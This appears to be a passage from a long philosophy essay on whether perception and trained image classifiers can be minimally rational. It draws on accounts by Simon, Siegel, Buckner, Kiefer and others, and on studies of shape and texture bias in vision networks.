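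Thorstad, in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, defends a version of bounded rationality that focuses on processes. He argues that people should often use rules that ignore part of their evidence, and that we should judge such a rule by how well it does across a whole environment. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives an example of a sensible method leading to a choice that looks irrational. Someone booking a hotel for a conference decides to take the first room she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles and meets a few other conditions. She turns down an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, and ends up with a barely adequate one near the top of her price range.

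Simon would call the choice rational because of how she reached it. He writes, "Behavior is procedurally rational when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". Thorstad prefers to assess the method and the result separately, so a good method can produce a result that is open to criticism. His approach suits perception better than Simon's definition does, because nobody deliberates about how a stick in a pond will look. It also means that even if the visual system uses the best methods available to a creature with limited means, its results need not be rational, or even open to assessment as rational or irrational.

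Mandelbaum and colleagues object that limited resources can't explain every departure from Bayes's rule. A shortage of time or memory explains why someone adjusts too little in response to evidence, but not why she adjusts in the wrong direction. One of their examples, about belief, is a 1975 experiment in which believing Christians read an invented news report. It described newly discovered letters in which New Testament writers admitted that Jesus was not divine. The readers who accepted the report became more confident that he was divine.

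Their other example is the size-weight illusion. Efficient coding partly answers them here, because a system that reserves its precision for common objects saves a limited resource. But they also describe a stranger version. Won and colleagues (2019) stacked three boxes of the same apparent size, one weighing 250 g and the others 30 g each. People lifted the heavy box alone and then all three together, and reported that the single box felt heavier than the stack, although the stack included that box and weighed 310 g.

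An account based on density might still predict this. The stack has three times the volume of the single box but only 1.24 times the weight, so it is much less dense. But predicting the report doesn't make the experience rational. If "heavier" means having more weight, no consistent set of beliefs allows a box to be heavier than a stack that contains it. Perhaps the feeling of heaviness represents some mixture of weight and density, and people are only using the wrong word for it. To decide between these possibilities, we need to know what the experience represents, and we can't learn that from how well a formula fits people's answers.

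### Who says what there is to see?

In *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye*, Felin, Koenderink and Krueger (2016) raise a more general objection, which applies to bounded rationality as much as to perfect rationality. Simon wrote that "rationality is bounded when it falls short of omniscience". To measure how far an animal falls short, someone has to know everything it could have seen and which option was best. Felin and colleagues think that Simon replaced the all-knowing agent of economics with an all-seeing scientist. The same objection applies to the ideal observer, the imaginary perceiver that does as well as possible with the available information, because it can only be ideal at a task that somebody has already defined.

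In the ridge experiment, Ernst and Banks chose height as the relevant quantity and treated the seen ridge and the felt ridge as one object. A person in a cluttered kitchen has to work out for herself what the objects are, and what she notices depends on what she is doing. A commentary on Rahnev and Denison makes much the same point. Bayes's rule gives the most probable value of a quantity once a model specifies which quantities there are, but much of the difficulty in seeing lies in finding out which quantities and objects there are.

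*Mind, rationality, and cognition* (Chater, Felin and colleagues, 2017) collects several replies to the objection. In one, Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford distinguish two ways of explaining something as rational. A functional explanation describes what job a system does and how well it does it. An equilibrium explanation concerns only whether an agent's own beliefs, preferences and actions fit together. If, for example, a man prefers coffee to tea, tea to milk and milk to coffee, a trader could charge him a small fee for each swap and bring him back to the drink he started with. We can tell that his preferences don't fit together without knowing which drink is really best.

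Defenders of ideal-observer models accept that functional explanations of perception require an outside standard, but point out that biologists routinely use such standards. A physiologist can say that the heart's job is to pump blood, and that a particular heart does it badly, without claiming to know everything. This is a good defence of the models as science, but it weakens the case that perception is rational, because hearts are neither rational nor irrational, however well they pump. If perception is explained by its function in the same way, the explanation doesn't show that perception can be criticised as irrational.

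An equilibrium explanation looks more promising, because we do call coherence among a person's own states rational. It would also apply to the three boxes, since a person can notice that a part can't outweigh the whole without seeing everything. But Chater and Oaksford associate this kind of explanation with the study of decisions, and psychologists rarely apply it to perception. And as we saw with Pautz's objection to Siegel, it is unclear whether experiences have to cohere with one another as beliefs do.

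### Describing an inference and making one

Two springs can solve the problem of the block. Suppose that someone hooks a ring to both. One spring pulls it towards the 10 cm mark on a ruler, and the other, a quarter as stiff, pulls it towards the 12 cm mark. The ring comes to rest where the two forces balance:

1 × (10 − x) + 0.25 × (12 − x) = 0, so x = 10.4 cm

This is the same formula, with stiffness in place of reliability. The springs match Bayes's rule exactly without inferring anything, so behaviour that fits the rule doesn't by itself show that a system is making an inference.

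Those who think that the brain really performs Bayesian inference can answer that it does more than the springs. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy calls the brain "literally Bayesian". He and Andy Clark defend the predictive processing theory, which says that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and works to reduce its errors. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, class both as realists about Bayesian models, meaning that they think a successful model describes things that exist in the mind or brain. Colombo and his coauthors also count Michael Rescorla as a realist, because he argues from the success of Bayesian psychology that mental representations are real.

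Colombo and colleagues think this realism is premature. Its defenders often begin by observing that creatures must deal with uncertainty to survive. It doesn't follow that creatures do so as Bayes's rule says, since there are other formal theories of uncertainty. In one of these, a creature can have a range of probabilities for rain, say from 0.5 to 0.8, instead of a single figure. Colombo and colleagues argue that the Bayesian theory is not clearly simpler, more unifying or more rational than its rivals. They suggest that it is popular partly because statistics and computer science supply so many ready-made tools for it. They think philosophers should suspend judgment about whether the brain is Bayesian.

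Nico Orlandi accepts much of the Bayesian science but denies that it shows vision to be inference. On Orlandi's view, what Bayesians call a prior may just be a bias in the visual system's wiring, shaped by the environment, rather than something the system represents and uses as a premise. A visual system wired to respond as if light came from above would then be more like the springs than like someone who believes that light comes from above.

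The experiment with the ridges shows how hard it is to decide between these views. People changed the weights within a second as the picture became noisier, whereas a spring's stiffness is fixed. But Ernst and Banks themselves suggested a way for the brain to do this without calculating any variances. Suppose each neuron in two groups, one for sight and one for touch, responds most strongly to a particular height. A clear picture produces a sharp peak of activity in the sight group, and a noisy picture produces a broad one. If the brain multiplies the two groups' patterns, the result automatically lies nearer the sharper peak. A realist can say that the width of the peak represents the uncertainty, while a sceptic can say that it is simply an effect of the noise that happens to have the right consequences.

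Experiments could still make realism more or less plausible. If the brain stores a prior separately from the rest of the process, researchers should be able to change the prior alone and see the effects elsewhere. They could train people in a room where nearly all the blocks are tall, then test them on a new task with different noise and rewards. If people's estimates shifted by the amount expected from a new prior, it would be hard to explain the shift as habits tied to the training task. That result would suggest that something in the brain plays the role of a prior. It would not settle whether the person infers anything, since Boghossian requires that she take her premises to support her conclusion, and Siegel requires that she respond to her information in the right way.

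### Is good performance enough?

Suppose that the realists are right and the visual system really does follow Bayes's rule. This would still not guarantee that an experience is rational, because the rule says nothing about where the priors should come from. Jill fears without good reason that Jack is angry, and her visual system might treat that fear as a prior of 0.9. Suppose that angry men have a neutral expression 2 times in 10 and calm men 8 times in 10:

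Jill: (0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

someone with a prior of 0.3: (0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.10

Both calculations are correct, but only Jill's makes anger the more probable expression, and it might lead her to see anger in a neutral face, which is the experience Siegel thinks is irrational. A Bayesian could add that priors must be well founded. That requirement is sensible, but it concerns Jill's grounds for her fear, not how well her visual system handles uncertainty.

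Bad performance doesn't show that a process is irrational either. The Christians who became more confident after accepting the report and the people who felt that the small box was heavier both moved in the opposite direction from the one Bayes's rule seems to recommend. We readily call the Christians irrational, but it isn't obvious that we should say the same of the people who misjudged the box. The difference seems to depend on what kind of state the departure from the rule affected, and whether the people can be answerable for it. It can't lie in how far each group departed from the rule.

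An ideal-observer model can measure how well a process does a certain job, but people can also assess how well springs, hearts and thermometers do theirs. So good performance isn't sufficient for a process to be rationally evaluable. It isn't necessary either, since much human reasoning performs badly and is still evaluable.

Performance can still be relevant evidence. A clear view is a better reason to trust sight than a blurred one, and people give sight more weight when their view is clearer, even when the clarity changes every few seconds. This looks more like responding to the strength of a reason than the argument from illusions would lead one to expect. But someone could also build a device that loosened one of the springs whenever its window fogged up. A defender of rational perception has to appeal to something other than performance to explain why the woman holding the block is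 responding to a reason and the device is not. One candidate is Siegel's claim that a person's experiences belong to her outlook on the world.

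## Could a trained vision network be minimally rational?

The device that loosens a spring when its window fogs up does what its builder designed it to do. A vision network, an artificial neural network trained to classify or describe images, is harder to judge because nobody designs its inner workings in detail. They develop from examples, much as the bird learned to avoid orange wings and the chess master learned to see castlings. Whether this is enough for minimal rationality depends on how the network works and on where one sets the minimum.

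### From pixels to edges

A digital picture is a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one small square. A convolutional network, the classic kind of vision network, moves small filters over this grid. Each filter is also a grid of numbers, called weights. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the brightness beneath it and adds up the results.

Suppose that part of a picture is bright on the left and dark on the right, and that a 3 by 3 filter has positive weights on its left side and negative ones on its right:

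picture, each of three rows: 9 9 9 1 1

filter, each of three rows: 1 0 −1

The filter fits over this strip in three positions:

columns 1 to 3: 3 × (9 − 9) = 0

columns 2 to 4: 3 × (9 − 1) = 24

columns 3 to 5: 3 × (9 − 1) = 24

The filter gives 0 where the brightness is even and a high value at the vertical edge. It also gives 0 at a horizontal edge, because its left and right columns cover the same brightnesses. An edge that runs from dark to bright gives a negative result, which networks usually replace with 0, so detecting that edge requires a separate filter.

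The next layer applies the same procedure to the results of the first. One of its units might add the results for a vertical edge and a nearby horizontal edge and subtract 30:

both edges: 24 + 24 − 30 = 18

vertical edge only: 24 + 0 − 30 = −6, replaced with 0

This unit is active only when both edges are present, so it works as a crude corner detector. Later layers can combine corners and curves into more complicated shapes. Rothschild (2026) cites evidence in *The New Associationism* that successive layers of trained vision networks encode increasingly abstract features, from edges and textures to parts of objects.

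### How training sets the weights

Before training, the weights are random and the network's answers are useless. In supervised learning, engineers train the network on pictures with the correct labels, such as "cat" or "car". A formula called the loss measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. Gradient descent then changes each weight slightly to reduce the loss.

A single weight is enough to show one step. Suppose that the input is 2, the weight is 0.3 and the correct output is 1, and that the loss is the square of the error:

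output: 2 × 0.3 = 0.6

loss: (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16

slope of the loss: 2 × (0.6 − 1) × 2 = −1.6

new weight, moving a tenth of the slope downhill: 0.3 + 0.16 = 0.46

new output: 2 × 0.46 = 0.92

new loss: (0.92 − 1)² = 0.0064

A real network has millions of weights or more, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes the slope for all of them together. Engineers repeat the step over a huge number of pictures.

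Training also tends to bring similar pictures together. Just before the final layer, the network has turned each picture into a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. The final layer can separate cats from cars only if their points lie in different regions. If two cats are at (8, 1) and (7, 2) and a car is at (1, 9), the cats are about 1.4 apart, while the first cat is about 10.6 from the car. These distances resemble those in the exemplar model of the monkey and the berry, except that training has produced the dimensions too.

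Many newer networks are image transformers, which cut a picture into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, the network calculates how relevant each patch is to every other and mixes their information accordingly. An ear in one corner can therefore affect how the network processes a tail in the opposite corner from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional filter combines only neighbouring squares. Image transformers have much less built-in structure than convolutional networks, which must treat all small areas of a picture alike, but they also learn to recognise objects, usually from more data. Rothschild's claim that this learning is feasible only when a network must treat all small areas alike is therefore too strong.

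### What AI researchers call rational

In AI research, "rational" usually describes how well a system performs. According to *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018), researchers commonly identify rationality with maximising expected utility, a measure of how good the outcomes are. The computer scientist Stuart Russell distinguishes several versions of rationality. A system has bounded optimality if it does as well as its limited computing power allows. A good image classifier on a phone might come close to this. A system has meta-level rationality if it also makes the best choice of what to compute. An ordinary classifier can't choose what to compute, because it performs the same calculations on every picture, however easy or hard.

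As we saw with the springs, good performance doesn't make a system open to assessment as rational or irrational. In *AI as Arational Intelligence?*, Füchslin and Flumini (2022) call neural networks arational. They mean that nobody can describe a network's ability in a suitable way, not that the network performs poorly. A suitable description would use a public language, build complex statements from simpler ones by rules, and allow an informed reader to check it. Its parts would mean something in the subject the system deals with, and together they would determine the meaning of the whole.

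A complete list of weights lets anyone copy a network exactly, but it fails the last requirement. Füchslin and Flumini point out that if the format of the input changes, there is generally no obvious way to adapt the network except to translate the input back or retrain. Suppose pictures arrived as lists of outlines instead of grids of brightness. A written instruction such as "count the legs" would still make sense, but the weights would not work as they are.

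Füchslin and Flumini use "arational" in a different sense from the one that applies to sneezes. They also apply it to people, including chess players who pick promising moves by rules of thumb that nobody has managed to write down, and mathematicians who conjecture a theorem long before they can prove it. The man in the post office, who can't say how he judged the clerk, would qualify too. So a network could be arational in their sense and still be open to rational criticism. They leave open whether every such ability has a suitable description that could be found.

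### Recruited for what they indicate

Dretske's bird already had a state that indicated orange wings, and its sickness gave that state a new effect. Something similar can happen in a network. Suppose a trained network has a unit that is active when a picture contains stripes, and an engineer trains only the last layer to recognise zebras. At first, the stripe unit has a random influence on the score for "zebra". But it is active in most pictures of zebras, where a higher score reduces the loss, so gradient descent strengthens the unit's connection to that score. If the unit had indicated wheels, training would have given it a different influence. So the unit gained its effect because of what it indicated.

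Ordinary training adjusts all the layers at once, so what a unit indicates and what it does develop together. This makes the comparison with the bird less exact, but each small adjustment still depends on what the unit indicates at that point. A thermostat is less like the bird than the network is. An electrician connects the metal strip to the heating because she knows what the bending indicates, so her knowledge explains the wiring. The engineer who trains the network chooses the labels and the loss, but she doesn't decide that the stripe unit should favour "zebra", and she may not know the unit exists.

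One objection is that animals receive nothing like labels. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, has said that supervised learning doesn't happen in nature. Rothschild answers that what happens next can serve as the label for an earlier prediction, and he cites research in which dopamine signals in mammals' brains track the difference between expected and actual reward. So the bird and the network may learn in broadly similar ways. But the butterfly made the bird ill, whereas a wrong answer does the network no harm. If a creature's reasons must be connected with what is good or bad for it, this difference matters more than the source of the labels.

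Suppose the engineer now copies the finished weights onto a million phones. On Dretske's account, an animal doesn't blink at a puff of air for a reason, because nothing in its own life gave the puff its effect. Nothing in a phone's history gave the stripe unit its effect either. So the network in the laboratory seems to classify a picture as a zebra for a reason while the copies do not, although they all give the same answers. One could avoid this conclusion by treating the original and its copies as a single network with a single history. Animals don't pass on what they have learned by duplicating their brains, so Dretske's examples don't show whether the copies should count as sharing the original's history.

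### Similarity, fit and control

Buckner's account of practical inference suits vision networks better than most accounts do, because it requires judgments of similarity rather than language. A trained network classifies by something like similarity, and how it represents a picture explains the result. If it labels an upside-down zebra as a fence, we can't explain the mistake by describing the picture only as one of a zebra. We have to say how the network represented the picture, just as we had to describe the white van as the dog saw it.

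Buckner also requires the features that a judgment relies on to fit the environment. Whether a network meets this condition depends on what it has learned to match and where people use it. Low loss on the training images doesn't guarantee a good fit elsewhere.

Control is the condition that an ordinary classifier lacks. A cat that finds a poor match can hesitate or look again, whereas the classifier produces its label and stops. However, its final layer usually gives a probability for each label, and an engineer could add a rule that requests another photograph if the highest is below 0.8:

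zebra 0.97, horse 0.03: answer "zebra"

zebra 0.52, horse 0.48: request another photograph

This looks like what the cat does, and it takes one line of code. Buckner could accept such simple control, since he is looking for the lower bound of rational inference, or he could require the system to learn for itself when its matches are unreliable. The stricter requirement seems closer to what he wants, because a network can give a high probability to a picture unlike anything in its training, and a fixed rule would never correct that.

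### Buckner's rational machines

Buckner's book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* makes a broader claim about networks. In its first chapter, Buckner (2023), in *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, argues that their successes make it much more plausible that rational cognition can arise without innate theories or concepts. Nativists think that minds need such knowledge from the start. One of them, the psychologist Gary Marcus, expresses the dispute in a formula:

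cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for algorithms, *r* for formats of representation, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. According to Marcus, empiricists set *r* and *k* to zero, minimize *a* and leave the rest to experience. Buckner replies that a mind with no structure would learn as little as a slab of stone, and that nearly all influential empiricists knew this. His own moderate empiricism allows several innate faculties, including perception, memory, imagination and attention, as long as they are general and contain no ready-made knowledge of particular subjects.

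On this view, a network that only classifies pictures corresponds at most to one faculty, perception, so the book's title doesn't imply that such a network is already a rational machine. Buckner hopes to test the old dispute over innate knowledge by building some systems with it and others without it, and comparing how successful or humanlike they are. That could show which design works better, but we would still need an account of rationality to decide whether the better system was rational.

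Rushing and Herrmann (2025), in their *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, think the book succeeds in using machine learning to inform philosophy. They credit Buckner with exposing a double standard, in which sceptics dismiss networks for their mistakes while overestimating how well people do. Their main criticism is that the book also aims to show how the history of philosophy can guide machine learning, but gives engineers too little help in deciding which old ideas to adopt. For example, the medieval philosopher Ibn Sina thought that the mind processes sensory information into more and more abstract forms, but engineers who build layered networks would already be familiar with that idea. They also complain that Buckner doesn't state his theory of the faculties formally, which makes it hard to derive predictions from it and test them. This imprecision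 also matters for minimal rationality, because the theory doesn't specify how many faculties a system needs, or how they must work together, for the whole system to count as rational.

A second critical commentary, *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, from a 2024 panel on the book, considers two problems that Jerry Fodor raised for Hume's theory of the mind. One is how a past connection between bells and food makes the thought of a bell lead to the thought of food. Buckner appeals to networks that learn to generate new pictures of a category. The commentary objects that such a network could at best explain how someone pictures a bell, not why food comes to mind next. This seems right, although a network that learned to predict what follows a bell would answer Fodor better.

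### Cubes behind cylinders

Fodor's other problem is how people combine familiar ideas into new thoughts. It also bears on whether networks meet the conditions of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who count a step as a bare inferential transition only if the states involved have separate parts in a definite arrangement, as sentences do. A classifier that outputs a single label is a poor candidate. A better one is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures with captions so that each picture would end up close to its own caption. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* describes tests by Lewis, Nayak and colleagues of whether a CLIP model could handle different kinds of description. On new combinations, its accuracy was:

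- one object with a property, such as "red cube": above 92 per cent
- two objects with properties, such as "red cube and blue sphere": 31.4 per cent
- two objects in a relation, such as "cube behind cylinder": 0 per cent

A network that registered only which things and properties were present would do well on the first test and badly on the others. It could not tell a cube behind a cylinder from a cylinder behind a cube. The score of 0 is worse than guessing, so the model may also have favoured combinations that appeared in its training data.

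Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) looked for separate parts more directly. If a network represents "on" and "under" as parts that one can exchange, this sum should roughly hold for its lists of numbers:

mug on table − mug under table + bowl under table ≈ bowl on table

It rarely did. This is evidence against one simple kind of structure, in which the parts of a description add up, but a network could combine those parts in some other way. The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show how current systems would perform. According to the commentary, even ChatGPT-4o still struggled, but that model is also old now.

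Higher scores would not settle the question, since a system might tell the two scenes apart without using anything like a sentence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's contrast between inference and association provides another test. Someone who learns that bananas are really red stops inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana. A classifier can't learn this by being told. An engineer would have to retrain it on pictures of red bananas to change its answers, and this need for repeated exposure is characteristic of association.

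### Networks that settle on an interpretation

Kiefer (2017), in *Literal Perceptual Inference*, denies that inference requires language-like structure. In simple cases, whether we can infer wet streets from rain depends on how often streets are wet when it rains, and the strength of a learned association between the two depends on the same proportion. Kiefer concludes that simple inductive inference may be no different from association.

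Kiefer takes his positive account of inference from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. For Harman, to infer is to revise one's whole view so that it explains more and fits together better, while changing as little as possible. Kiefer argues that some artificial networks do exactly this. His clearest example is a network that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1983. Each unit stands for a statement and is on or off, and the connections between units represent how well the statements fit together. The network tends to settle into states with low "energy", a measure of how badly its hypotheses fit the evidence and one another.

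Suppose that the evidence is a set of stripes. The unit for "zebra" has a threshold of 2 and a connection of 4 to the stripes. The unit for "horse" has a threshold of 0.5 and a connection of 1, because a horse might be wearing a striped blanket. A connection of −5 between the two units reflects the fact that one animal can't be both. To find the energy, one adds the thresholds of the units that are on and subtracts the connections between them:

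neither: 0

zebra: 2 − 4 = −2

horse: 0.5 − 1 = −0.5

both: 2 + 0.5 − 4 − 1 + 5 = 2.5

The network will most often settle on "zebra". While the horse unit is off, the zebra unit comes on with a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Bayes's rule gives the same probability if the prior odds of a zebra are e⁻² (about 0.14 to 1) and stripes are e⁴ (about 55) times as probable with a zebra as without one.

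The ring between two springs also comes to rest where the energy is lowest, so settling isn't enough for inference. Kiefer also requires that the states can be true or false. He favours the view that a network represents the world if its overall structure mirrors the structure of what causes its input, as a map mirrors a town. Such a network can also produce states when there is no picture, as people do in dreams. On this view, the springs have far too little structure to represent anything.

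Most image classifiers may not be minimally rational either. They are feedforward, so information passes from the picture to the label without returning, whereas Kiefer's examples are generative networks, which also model how the world produces the input. He says that, on his view of representation, simple feedforward systems may not count as representing, and so may not perform genuine inference. The Helmholtz machine is a network that learns with the help of a generative model but recognises things in a single upward pass. Kiefer thinks it arguably doesn't maximise coherence in Harman's sense, although training makes its interpretations more coherent.

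Kiefer's account seems to rule out irrational inferences, because he identifies inferences by their tendency to produce true results from true inputs, and he calls any process with that tendency rational. He answers that apparent irrationality comes from misrepresenting the problem. Someone who forgets how rare zebras are, for instance, would in effect start from even odds and arrive at a probability of 0.98, so on his view she has reasoned correctly about the wrong problem. But we could describe Jill the same way, as reasoning correctly from the assumption that Jack is probably angry. So even if generative networks literally infer, Kiefer's account leaves little room to criticise their inferences as irrational, a criticism Siegel's account was meant to allow.

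### The visual system without the woman

Siegel suggests that experiences are open to rational assessment because they belong to a person's outlook on the world. A classifier doesn't seem to have an outlook. If it labels a photograph "snow" and then labels a nearly identical one, taken a second later, "beach", it hasn't contradicted itself, because it doesn't retain the first answer.

The weights do last, and in a sense they contain general information, such as that zebras have stripes. But information is an outlook only if it is someone's outlook. Siegel's critics doubt that a process in Jill's visual system can count as something Jill does. The problem is worse for an image classifier, which is like the visual system of the woman at the pond but doesn't belong to a person. There is no one whose further beliefs its answers could support, or whose fears could distort them.

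Suppose an engineer trains a network on photographs in which someone has labelled the neutral faces of black men "angry", and the network then labels new faces the same way. The result resembles Jill's experience and may have worse consequences, but we would direct our criticism at the people who chose the labels or relied on the answers. Those people have outlooks, and the network's errors may reflect those outlooks. That is enough to explain what has gone wrong without calling the network irrational.

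### After the weights stop changing

Jenkin's case for perception that responds to reasons depends on learning. The chess master sees castlings because she once had beliefs about the rules. A network also changes through long exposure to examples, but no beliefs guide the change, so its training is more like how the babies learned to distinguish faces. The learning stops once the engineer fixes the weights. A classifier in use is therefore like a man who keeps seeing anger in his friend's frown however often the cause is a migraine, because new examples no longer change how it responds.

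Rothschild argues that training by association can produce something that isn't itself associative. If he is right, the fact that a network was trained by association doesn't show that it can't respond to reasons. He thinks that gradient descent supports a modest form of associationism, because it learns gradually, by correcting errors, and uses the same rule for very different tasks. But he distinguishes this slow training from the fast processing that a finished network performs. This doesn't show that an image classifier responds to reasons, and his examples of fast processing that looks like reasoning come from large language models.

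Many of those models now accept pictures and can use examples that a user supplies. Suppose a user shows one of them three photographs of an invented kind of bird, labelled "dax", and asks whether a fourth bird is a dax. The model may answer correctly even though its weights haven't changed. If she then says that she mislabelled two of the photographs, it may change its answer. This looks much more like giving up a conclusion after losing a premise than anything a plain classifier can do. To check that the model isn't just copying the label of the most similar photograph, she could keep the labels the same and explain in words that a dax is any bird with a notched tail.

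The change lasts only as long as the examples remain available to the model, so it doesn't meet the usual definition of perceptual learning, which requires a lasting effect. It may not be a change in anything like perception either. In many such systems, a separate vision network first turns each photograph into numbers, and the user's words don't affect this step. Her explanation can therefore change the model's answer without changing its visual processing. Similarly, what the woman at the pond knows affects her belief about the stick but doesn't stop it from looking bent.

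### Whose goals?

Laukaityte and Colombo mention computer scientists who think that artificial systems sometimes draw better inferences than people. Laukaityte and Colombo themselves judge a transition partly by the creature's goals and its state of energy or motivation. An image classifier has no hunger to satisfy and no predators to avoid, so something else would have to make one transition better for it than another.

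The loss is one candidate. It distinguishes better answers from worse ones, but it is used only in training, and nothing in a finished classifier registers whether an answer was right. The goals of the people who use the network are another candidate. Suppose an app gives a mushroom a 0.95 probability of being edible. That is good enough for sorting photographs but not for deciding whether to eat the mushroom. The same step from picture to label would then be rational for one user and irrational for another, even though the network is the same. This isn't absurd, because an ecological standard allows the value of a process to vary with its surroundings. But it makes the network's rationality depend entirely on what other people want from it, and by that standard a thermostat could be rational too.

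### The conditions compared

The table applies the accounts to an ordinary image classifier whose training has finished. The last column separates verdicts that philosophers have given on machines or networks from those that one can only infer from the conditions in their accounts.

| Account | Main condition | Does the classifier meet it? | Whose verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Learning gave a state its effect because of what it indicates | Largely, though copies are doubtful | Inferred |
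| Boghossian | The thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion and is responsible for the step | No | His own, about machines |
| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | A built-in rule connects language-like states | Probably not | Inferred |
| Buckner | Similarity, fit with the environment and control | Similarity yes, fit sometimes, control only if someone adds it | Inferred from his account of practical inference |
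| Kiefer | States that represent the world change so as to fit together better | Perhaps not, though generative networks do | His own |
| Siegel | The state belongs to a subject's outlook | No | Inferred |
| Jenkin | The process can change in response to reasons | No, once the weights are fixed | Inferred |
| Laukaityte and Colombo | The transition fits the system's goals and surroundings | Only if it can borrow its users' goals | Inferred; they leave artificial systems open |

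Füchslin and Flumini are not in the table because their verdict, that networks are arational, is about how people can describe an ability.

Several of these answers would change if the classifier were part of a larger system, such as a robot that uses it to find its charging station. The robot might keep a map of the building, move closer when the classifier's probabilities are low, and stop relying on a sign after finding the wrong room behind it. It would have a simple kind of control, and a goal that doesn't depend on what a user wants. Its map might even be the beginning of an outlook. But these would be features of the robot. The classifier would work exactly as before, and its role would be like that of the visual system in the woman at the pond.

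## Do vision networks classify for the right reasons?

Suppose engineers train a network to recognise cows. In 95 per cent of their cow pictures, the cow stands on grass, and none of their other pictures contains grass. A network that responded only to grass would label 95 per cent of the cows correctly and never mistake anything else for a cow. It would do just as well on new pictures from the same collection, but it would miss every cow on a beach.

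Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network's answers depend on something that merely accompanies the object in pictures like those it was trained on, such as the grass around a cow. You can't tell from its score on such pictures whether it has learned a shortcut, because a network that responded to the cow itself would score about as well. An experimenter has to vary the cow and the grass separately to find out which one the network responds to.

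On most accounts of minimal rationality, an ordinary classifier doesn't act for reasons in the full sense. But to say whether it has good or bad reasons, we first need to know which features of a picture its answers depend on.

### Taking one cue away

One way to find out is to remove a feature and see how much worse the network does. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, did this with 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories. They altered each photograph in four ways:

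- To disrupt the shape of the whole object, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt the shapes of its parts, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid.
- To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps most edges.
- To remove colour, they turned the picture grey.

Twenty people saw one version of each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of category names. The networks classified the same pictures. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, kept 80 per cent of its normal accuracy when texture was weakened and 83 per cent when the overall shape was scrambled. When the parts were scrambled too, it kept only 28 per cent, whereas people kept 76 per cent. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shapes, such as the curve of an ear, rather than texture.

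The four alterations were not equally drastic. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Part of the contrast between 80 and 28 per cent may therefore arise because the shuffle removed more of its cue than the filter did. This problem doesn't affect the comparison with people, who saw the same pictures as the networks, and there ResNet-50 depended on intact parts more than people did. Much of that difference came from training, since a ResNet-50 trained by more modern methods kept 62 per cent of its accuracy on the same shuffled pictures.

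### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Burgert and colleagues were challenging one of the best-known experiments on vision networks. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make images whose shape and texture conflict. One image had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave its highest score, 63.9 per cent, to "Indian elephant".

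They made 1,280 such images and asked people to click on the category they saw, telling them that there was no right or wrong answer. Their measure counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent, compared with 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50. Three other networks scored between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent.

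The training pictures seem to explain much of this. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand categories. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to contain an object's outline. For 70 per cent of ImageNet pictures, the right label was among its five best guesses. So a network could do well on ImageNet without detecting outlines, and could rely on texture instead.

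To remove the shortcut, they repainted every training picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The accuracy of the network limited to small patches fell to 10 per cent. A normal ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent and was more robust to most kinds of distortion, though not to blurring. The design of ResNet-50 therefore does not force it to favour texture.

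The experiment also has faults. Burgert and colleagues point out that the repainting covers the background as well as the object, so the texture fills more of the picture than the shape does. People answered by clicking buttons that showed silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that many of the images are hard to make out. They had 88 people identify shapes and textures, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the images from 2018, agreement was 0.73 on shape but only 0.29 on texture.

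Kim and colleagues also object to the formula. Suppose that one network recognises 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures, and another recognises 80 and 20 per cent:

first network: 8 ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.8

second network: 80 ÷ (80 + 20) = 0.8

The first network can recognize almost nothing from either cue, but both networks have the same shape bias. Shape bias can even rise when a network gets worse at recognizing texture and its ability to recognize shape stays the same.

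Their replacement contains 6,000 pictures in 20 categories. People recognise half of the categories, such as hourglasses, mainly by shape, and the other half, such as brain coral, mainly by texture. Each picture isolates one cue, and human agreement rises to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. The score is 1 divided by the position of the right label in the network's full ranking, so a label in fourth place scores 0.25. On average, convolutional networks ranked the right label first for 46 per cent of the shapes and 63 per cent of the textures. They can therefore use shape quite well when it is the only cue.

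These findings are less contradictory than the titles of the papers suggest, because the experiments measure different things. Imagine a network that gives a cat's shape 3 points and a texture 5 points, and that needs at least 2 points to choose a label:

ordinary cat: 3 + 5 = 8 for "cat", so "cat"

cat with elephant skin: 3 for "cat", 5 for "elephant", so "elephant"

cat with no texture: 3 for "cat", so "cat"

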